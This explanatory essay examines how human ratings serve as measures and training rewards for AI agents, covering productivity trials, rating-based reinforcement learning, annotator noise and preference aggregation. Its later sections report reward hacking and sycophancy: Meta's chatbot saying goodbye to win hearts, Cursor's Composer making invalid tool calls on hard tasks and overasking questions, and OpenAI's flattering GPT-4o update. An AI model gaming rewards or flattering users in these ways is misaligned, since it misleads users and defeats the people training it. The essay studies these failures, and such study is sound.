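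However, satisfaction sometimes diverged widely from task performance. One version of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and got an average satisfaction score of 5.60 out of 7, while GPT-5.4 completed 77% and got 5.56. When two agents had success rates within ten percentage points of each other, the simulated shopper preferred the worse one about 30% of the time. The judge with more evidence made this mistake about as often (31%), although it was almost always right when the success rates were further apart. A company choosing between two strong agents would need to check outcomes directly and run enough tasks to tell the agents apart.

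### Believing that an agent saved time

Even someone who does the work with an AI system can be wrong about how much it helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

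The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to Dubach in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, so their mistake was probably in comparing times with and without AI rather than in tracking how long they worked. To know how much time AI saved on a task, a developer would need to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody did the same task twice. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes it possible to estimate the average time saved, which developers can't work out from their own impressions.

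The result applies to early 2025 and to people working on large projects they already knew well. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. But these figures may well underestimate the benefit, because developers had become less willing to work without AI. Dubach reports that 30% to 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. If AI helped most on those tasks, the study did not measure AI's largest effects.

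METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI in 2026 than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the trial's method as now unreliable. Asking developers how much time they save would avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but METR warns that such estimates can also be quite unreliable.

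Perceived speed differs from satisfaction. Timing the work can disprove a developer's claim that AI saved them 20% of their time, but it can't disprove their claim that they were satisfied with the agent. A developer may happily accept a task that takes 19% longer if the agent did the tedious parts. The people who wouldn't do some tasks without AI clearly valued it, but that isn't evidence of how much faster it made them.

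A developer may be satisfied with an agent only because she wrongly believes it saved her time. A company could check for this by showing developers their measured times and asking them to rate the agent again.

Perceived effort is harder to check. In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people guide a robot arm along a path while tapping a rhythm. When the robot had more autonomy, people reported less workload. But their tapping wasn't clearly more accurate, and an index based on pupil size, meant to reflect mental effort, hardly changed. Perhaps people reported less effort because they could tell that the robot was doing more. The tapping and pupil measures may also have missed a real reduction. Since workload partly depends on how demanding the work feels, these measures can't show that people were wrong about it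 the way a stopwatch can show that they misjudged time.

### When to measure outcomes

Whether satisfaction is enough depends on what a company wants to know:

| Question | Is satisfaction enough? | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator like working with the robot? | Yes, if the people who answer are typical | Nothing |
| Would she rather steer it herself? | Partly | Which mode she chooses after trying both |
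| Did the agent change every order? | No | The orders in the database |
| Did it save her time? | No | Times for tasks randomly assigned with and without the agent |
| Should the company replace the old agent with the new one? | No | The work's quality and cost, as well as satisfaction |

The outcome measure has to suit the task. In the test with 25 agents, 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally, so checking only that a conversation had finished would have missed almost all the failures. An automatic check can also misjudge what the operator wanted, as happened with the user of the freelancing site.

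If operators' satisfaction doesn't match the outcomes, the company can tell them what happened and ask them to rate the agent again. Ratings that depended on a false belief should then fall, as the simulated users' ratings did in PersonaCUABench. If a person has seen that the autonomous mode needs fewer clicks and still prefers to steer her robot arm, she has not made a mistake, and the company should probably let her keep steering.

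Telling people how a task turned out won't settle every disagreement between their ratings and benchmark results. The OpenHands users whose opinions of GPT-5 differed from its benchmark results may have been right about their own work, which the benchmarks didn't include. The company also shouldn't always follow users' preferences, even informed ones. A developer may like an agent that skips security tests because it finishes sooner, but the people whose passwords are at risk don't rate the agent. The company should therefore check security separately, especially if it also trains the agent on developers' approval.

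## Training agents on noisy ratings

Ratings can also serve as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent tries different actions and a training algorithm makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The reward usually comes from a reward model fitted to people's ratings, so errors in those ratings affect what the agent learns. Random errors mostly mean that training needs more ratings. Biased errors, and disagreements between people who want different things, can change which behaviour the training favours.

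### Feedback on single actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had a person watch an agent and signal approval or disapproval of what it had just done. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict those signals and picks the action it predicts will get the most approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed the person had already considered each action's long-term effects. It also learns nothing from silence, since the person may have stopped paying attention.

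Knox and Stone suspected, but hadn't tested, that people would expect more of an agent as it improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog did this badly, passably or well on its first two walks, depending on the group. On the third walk, the dog took the same passable route in every group.

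People gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third walk got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been passable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People therefore tended to praise or punish the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a name for this comparison, the *advantage*:

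$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$. If the agent can usually expect 2 points, an action that leads to 3 should be rated +1. Once the agent has learned to get 4 points, the same action should be rated −1. If people gradually stop praising a good action because the agent has mastered it, an agent trained with TAMER can unlearn the action, while COACH stops adjusting how often the agent takes it.

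Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

Star ratings may have the same problem if operators' expectations rise, because a reward model that isn't given the date of each rating will treat a four from an agent's first week and a four from its tenth as equal.

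### Rating-based reinforcement learning

An operator usually rates a whole stretch of work, so the reward model has to infer how much each action contributed. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach with short video clips of a simulated robot, which a person sorts into classes such as "bad", "OK" and "good".

The reward model first gives every action in a clip a predicted reward, $\hat r$. Adding these up gives the clip's *return*:

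$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the clip, $T$ is its number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later steps count slightly less. The method then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1:

$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}$$

Suppose six clips have predicted returns of 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12. Rescaled, they are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.

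Next, the method sets boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. If she called two clips bad, two OK and two good, the boundaries fall at 0.25, halfway between the second and third returns, and at 0.65, halfway between the fourth and fifth. Only the counts have to match at this stage, so the two clips below 0.25 may not be the two she called bad.

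This makes one person's leniency mostly harmless. If she calls nearly everything good, the boundaries move down and the model can still learn which clips she likes best. But if a company pools ratings from lenient and strict people, the model applies one set of boundaries to everyone, and differences in how people use the scale become errors again unless the company corrects for them first.

The boundaries then determine how likely each rating is. With boundaries $B_0 = 0$ up to $B_n = 1$, the probability that the person puts a clip in class $i$ is

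$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between a class's two boundaries, so the minus sign makes that class the most likely. The setting $k$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor that class. For the clip at 0.3, $k = 10$ gives probabilities of 40% for bad, 56% for OK and 4% for good.

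The *loss* measures how badly the predictions fit the ratings. It is the sum over all clips of $-\log Q_\sigma(i)$, where $i$ is the class the person chose. For the clip at 0.3, a rating of "OK" adds 0.59 to the loss, "bad" adds 0.91, and "good" adds 3.21. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce this sum. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the robot on those rewards.

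White and colleagues describe $k$ as a model of how noisy the ratings are. With $k = 1$, the same clip has probabilities of 35%, 37% and 28%, which would suit a rater who is close to guessing. Yet Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that $k = 1$ gave the best average result in four of six tests with error-free simulated ratings. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but the results suggest that $k$ is a setting to tune and that its best value is weak evidence of how consistent the raters are.

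### Twenty people rating robots

White and colleagues had 20 people with no experience of the tasks teach simulated robots. Seven taught a robot to run, seven to swim and six to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order.

Robots trained on ratings ran about as well as robots trained on comparisons, and swam better. People gave 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, but each comparison involved two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing. They found rating less demanding and less frustrating, though they liked the two methods equally.

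White and colleagues also plot results for just the three most successful people on each of the running and swimming tasks, and the advantage of ratings is clearer there. But these plots leave out the other four people in each group, so it is hard to tell from them what an ordinary user could expect. One person's ratings produced a running robot that scored below −10, while most other final scores were above 20.

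The main study used only two classes, so a rating contained no more detail than a comparison. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips of the running robot with two to eight classes, and training worked better with three to seven than with two or eight. Two classes may have been one of the worst settings for the 20 participants. But people with less experience than the researcher might struggle to use seven classes consistently.

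### Learning from the order of ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) removes the boundaries. At each training step, its method, R4, draws one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted return, starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating.

For example, suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. The loss would be 0 if the ranks matched the ratings. Exact ranks jump when two returns change places, so the method uses smooth approximations that let training reduce the loss gradually.

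Kharyal and colleagues object that the original loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of that class's range, even though some good clips are better than others. According to the formula, this is roughly true of the middle classes, but the loss pulls clips in the lowest class towards 0 and clips in the highest class towards 1. Either way, it tends to flatten real differences between clips with the same rating. The ranking loss does not affect those differences once the classes are in the right order. It also lets people add a class while they are rating, for instance when they see a clip worse than any they have rated so far.

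In simulations, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the original method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Robots trained with R4 learned significantly faster than those trained with any of the other four methods on three of six tasks, and finished with significantly higher scores on four.

They then collected ratings from eight people, seven of whom rated a robot arm reaching for a target and six a one-legged robot hopping. People could choose how many classes to use, and they chose between 4 and 12. For each person, the researchers used 100 ratings to train reward models with both methods. The average final scores, where higher is better, were:

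| Task | R4 | Original method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −27.7 | −44.6 | .005 |
| Hopping | 1,410 | 724 | .006 |

These differences are large, and they came from the same ratings. However, the figures reported for reaching fit a statistical test on five values per method rather than seven, so the test may have left out two people or averaged the results differently. The original method also does worse with too many classes, so letting people use up to 12 probably put it at a disadvantage.

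R4 may have a weakness when a participant gives a particular rating only once, as some did. The method draws one clip from every rating class, so that clip would appear in every draw, and a careless rating of it could have a large effect.

The scores for running, swimming, reaching and hopping came from each task's built-in measure of success. Neither study had people rate the robots trained on their own ratings, so it is unclear whether the better-scoring robots would have satisfied them more.

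Kharyal and colleagues also analysed the effect of rating errors. On average, the ranking loss is smallest when a clip's predicted rank equals its average rating. The model should therefore still learn the right order even if errors are frequent, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. The analysis leaves out that errors also affect which clips the method draws together.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

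Companies that train chatbots often ask annotators which of two replies is better, instead of asking for a rating. A lenient annotator and a strict one who prefer the same reply then give the same answer. The usual way to turn these answers into rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each reply a score $u$ and assumes that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

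Only the gap between the scores matters. It equals the *log-odds* of the preference, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, so if annotators choose A over B 80% of the time, A's score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows where the formula comes from. Each annotator has her own score for each reply. When she compares two replies, a random error with a particular distribution shifts each score slightly, and she picks the reply whose score is then higher. Under these assumptions, people will sometimes contradict themselves, especially when two replies are about equally good. But a standard reward model learns one set of scores from everyone's pooled answers, even though each annotator has her own.

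### Random flips and biased errors

Suppose 80% of annotators' real preferences favour A over B, but 20% of all answers come out reversed, perhaps because people click the wrong button. A gets the answers that correctly favour it, plus the reversed answers of people who prefer B:

$$0.80 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.68$$

The reward model still ranks A first, but the gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. In general, if the true preference is $p$ and the flip rate is $f$, the observed preference is $\frac{1}{2} + (1 - 2f)(p - \frac{1}{2})$, so the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the answers flip.

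With flips, though, showing that people prefer A takes nearly four times as many comparisons. Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. At the same 20% flip rate, the gap for a preference of 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a preference of 0.60 falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. The reward model will therefore understate how much worse the worst replies are.

Biased errors can reverse which of two replies is rated higher. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer an accurate reply to a confident but wrong one if they checked both carefully. If 30% of all answers flip at random, the accurate reply still gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54% of the votes. But if 30% of the annotators who would have preferred the accurate reply choose the wrong one because it sounds confident, and nobody switches the other way, the accurate reply gets 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Collecting more comparisons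 would only make the wrong result look more certain.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state during work could cause errors like this. For example, if tired annotators preferred short replies, a reward model trained on ratings from long shifts might learn to favour brevity. The inconsistent answers that Ghafouri and colleagues found would also distort a reward model if those answers lean towards permissiveness.

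Simulated errors are often less harmful than real ones could be. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models on labels for how strongly people prefer a reply, with some labels moved one level up or down. It calls this a systematic shift, but each direction is equally likely, so the errors mostly cancel except at the ends of the scale. A model that tolerates these errors could still fail if every annotator erred in the same direction.

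### Hidden context and the Borda count

People can also give different answers because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. This could be who the annotator is, what day it is or how she interpreted the instructions.

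A reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context provably ranks options by their *Borda count*, given unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. An option's Borda count is based on how often people prefer it to each other option, averaged over those options.

For example, suppose a company is choosing how a coding agent should behave. Under option A it never asks for permission, under B it asks only before risky changes, and under C it asks before every change. Sixty percent of developers rank these A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. The shares who prefer each option to each of the others are:

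| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most developers rank A first, but B gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to C. If the company had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4.

It is unclear whether B is the wrong choice. If the majority like A only slightly more than B, and the minority would hate an agent that never asks, B is a good compromise. If the majority care a lot about not being interrupted and the minority hardly mind either way, A would create more satisfaction overall. Developers would give the same answers in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. Ratings let people express how strongly they feel,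 but they are hard to add up because people use the scale differently.

A Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to rank the options A, C, B, then B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0 and A would win with 1.2.

Ordinary random error doesn't cause these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the reward model almost always ranks options by their average value to people. The example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because developers disagree about A but not about B.

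### Four remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle errors and disagreement in training data. These need different data and would treat the developers in the example differently:

| Remedy | Data it needs | Likely result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate error model for each annotator | Several annotators per comparison, and many comparisons from each | A wins, because the 40% look unreliable |
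| A distribution of scores for each option | Comparisons, without annotators' names | A has the highest average but the widest spread, so a cautious choice is B |
| More weight for consistent annotators | Repeated questions for each annotator | B still wins if both groups are equally consistent |
| A personal model for each operator | Many ratings from each operator | Each group gets its first choice |

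*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the first remedy. Its method estimates how often each annotator picks the left reply, the right reply or a tie, depending on which of the three is the true answer. The true answers are unknown, so the method alternates between estimating them from the annotators' votes and updating its estimates of how often each annotator makes each choice.

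Suppose two annotators who are each correct 60% of the time choose reply A, and a third who is correct 90% of the time chooses reply B. Suppose also that ties are impossible and that each reply is equally likely to be better before anyone votes. The probability of these votes is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. The method therefore gives B an 80% chance of being better, even though most of the annotators chose A.

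Huang and colleagues also give comparisons more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. Under their formula, though, an evenly split vote still has a weight of one half, and a unanimous vote counts at most twice as much. They report that the whole method beat standard ways of training language models on several benchmarks.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that everyone should agree. But the method treats annotators who often disagree with the rest as less reliable, so people with unusual needs would look much the same as careless ones.

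*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a weight to each comparison instead of each annotator. The weight is the probability that the answer matches the person's true preference. A weight of 1 means the answer is reliable, 0.5 means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is reversed. A weight of 0.8 reproduces the earlier fall from 0.80 to 0.68. The method needs only one annotator per comparison, but it works only if most answers are reliable.

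With the second remedy, a reward model gives each reply an average score and a spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The data didn't indicate which standard the annotators had used for each comparison. The researchers then measured how often each model rated a harmful reply above a safe one after a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

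| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using a very low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped when the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. It didn't help by itself. They used these models to score existing replies, not to train a chatbot.

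A company could also use the spread to detect that annotators are applying different standards. In another version of the model, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data, but 53% with both. However, a wide spread could also mean that annotators answered carelessly, and comparisons that don't record who made them can't show which.

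Comparisons also can't determine how wide the spreads are in absolute terms, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds extra labels, called anchors, to a model of this kind. In its simulations, ten annotators vote on each pair of replies, which would be expensive with real people.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes the third remedy, which is to weight each annotator's answers in proportion to a reliability score. The score combines several checks, including whether her answers stay the same over time, with different wording and in a different order. The paper suggests either averaging the results of these checks or using the lowest. An annotator who scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on three checks would get 0.77 with the first method and 0.5 with the second.

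This is still a proposal, and it needs many repeated questions. Each check takes 15 to 20, so three checks would take 45 to 60 per person. People can also be consistent but biased. For example, someone who always picks the longer reply would pass every check.

Personal models avoid having to combine people's preferences, because each operator's agent learns only from her ratings. The R4 study is some evidence that this is feasible, since Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each person from just 100 ratings. But they didn't compare these with a model trained on everyone's ratings, so the study doesn't show that personal models were better. The participants also all had the same goal and guidance on what counted as good behaviour, which left little room for their preferences to differ.

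The whole study took those participants only about an hour, including the instructions and questionnaires, because the clips were short. A developer who rates a coding agent after every ten-minute task would reach 100 ratings only after about 17 hours of the agent's work. Most OpenHands users who rated the agent did so in only one session, so a personal reward model would have almost no data to learn from. The speed control that Schwager and colleagues tested learned from drivers' overrides, which doesn't require ratings. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent might be the changes a developer makes to its code, although she may also change good code because her plans have changed.

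## What agents learn when they are rewarded for approval

Ratings can be a good guide to the quality of an agent's work until a company trains the agent on them. The agent can then earn more reward by doing better work or by exploiting errors in the ratings, and training reinforces both.

Suppose a coding agent's rating is the quality of its code plus a bonus for how reassuring its closing message is. Across its current replies, the standard deviation is 1 star for quality and 0.2 stars for the bonus, and the two are uncorrelated. Ratings then correlate with quality at .98, so a company could reasonably call them valid. But if sounding reassuring is much easier than writing better code, training on these ratings might raise the bonus by 2 stars and leave the code unchanged.

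A reward model adds errors of its own. Suppose the training algorithm generates four replies, has the reward model score them and reinforces the one with the highest score. If the model's errors vary as much as the replies' quality does, about half of the difference between the highest score and the average score is error. A person's random errors change from one rating to the next, but a reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, so the agent can learn to write whatever the model overrates.

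*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. When the reward is human approval, reward hacking often takes the form of *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### Love Reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. They call a heart an implicit signal, but it is an explicit rating, like a thumbs-up.

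They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link to satisfaction by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who gave hearts to a tenth of the replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying than users who gave none, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

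This is a correlation across people, so it may not predict what would happen if the chatbot earned more hearts. Someone who already likes chatbots may both give hearts and come back. People also return to many things they wish they used less, so returning doesn't necessarily mean they are satisfied.

The reward model learned from a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. It treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users probably didn't bother to react. Knox and Stone's method ignored silence for this reason. Still, the model's average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of .95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be from about .80 to .99. Meta hadn't trained any of these versions directly for hearts, so this was the easier case, like the coding agent's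 ratings before training.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| Version | Weights: helpfulness, safety, hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

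Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The hearts came from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, and all the figures are Meta's own. An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

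The losses are harder to interpret because the helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Only the differences between such scores are informative, so "16% less helpful" has no clear meaning. Still, Han and colleagues claim to have raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit their results for the aggressive version.

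The chatbot's goodbyes are the clearest example of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model picked up this association, so the chatbot learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user hadn't finished. In one case, a user kept typing gibberish and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

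But goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2% more of its replies. If those replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%. The rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

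It is unclear whether the cheerfulness was an improvement. It may have helped people who wanted encouragement, but someone with a bad plan may have needed a less cheerful reply and might not have given it a heart.

### Training on what developers do next

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on how developers respond to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's March 2026 account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it on a set of coding tasks. If the update hasn't made the model significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts again.

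At this speed, nearly all the feedback is about the version Cursor is training. Feedback on an older version could keep reinforcing a behaviour that was already strong enough.

The company reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for responses. It gives no sample sizes, baseline rates or confidence intervals. The faster responses could themselves have reduced complaints.

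An agent's edits can also survive more often without the agent writing better code. Suppose it gets 80 easy tasks, where 90% of its edits survive, and 20 risky ones, where 40% do. If it edits the code for every task, 80% of its edits survive. If it asks a question instead of attempting each risky task, 90% survive, though the agent has done less work.

Composer learned to ask clarifying questions rather than make risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have dropped steeply if they hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

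An earlier problem involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. An honest attempt then averages −0.6 on a task with a 20% chance of success and +0.6 on a task with an 80% chance, so an invalid call scores better only on the harder task. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor started counting them as negative examples.

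Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulations, but also less likely to go unnoticed. A simulation just records a higher score, whereas people who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model.

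That condition failed in both of their examples. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed developers, but the examples that would have shown this had been thrown away. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation.

The argument is stronger for failures that users notice quickly. A developer can tell that an agent has asked three questions and written nothing. She may not notice a security flaw before she gives feedback, which Cursor says it usually gets within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

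### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users didn't object quickly enough to stop the release, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models, but doesn't say what changed in this update.

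The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in more detail that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

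So OpenAI doesn't blame thumbs-up data alone, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs data would have helped isolate that data's effect, but neither post reports such a test.

The posts are more informative about why OpenAI released the model. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers.

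The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because thumbs-up ratings were one of its measures. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, that would have counted as success in the test.

### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined what can happen when people rely heavily on a chatbot's judgement. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

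Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, Claude sometimes confirmed people's claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

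The 1.5 million conversations don't show what users thought of them, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Rating is optional, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was especially helpful or bad.

In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was similar across topics, so it wasn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

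The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

The comparison is weak evidence that people generally change their minds about advice after acting on it, because the way the researchers identified cases affects the ratings. They often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" will tend to give a thumbs-down. Someone who sent the message and was happy with the result may not have been counted as a case. The signs of false beliefs included statements like "you've opened my eyes", which people would tend to write when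 they are also inclined to give a thumbs-up.

A better test would be to ask everyone who received a draft message to rate it immediately, and again a week after they decide whether to send it.

The result for false beliefs is still worrying. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted such beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory may give a later rating just as favourable as the first.

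Training on human feedback doesn't necessarily make chatbots more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the reward model choose the best from increasingly large groups. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little as the groups grew. The reward model therefore neither strongly favoured disempowering replies, as users' ratings might suggest it would, nor reliably discouraged them. But the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real effect.

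### Combining rewards and limiting training

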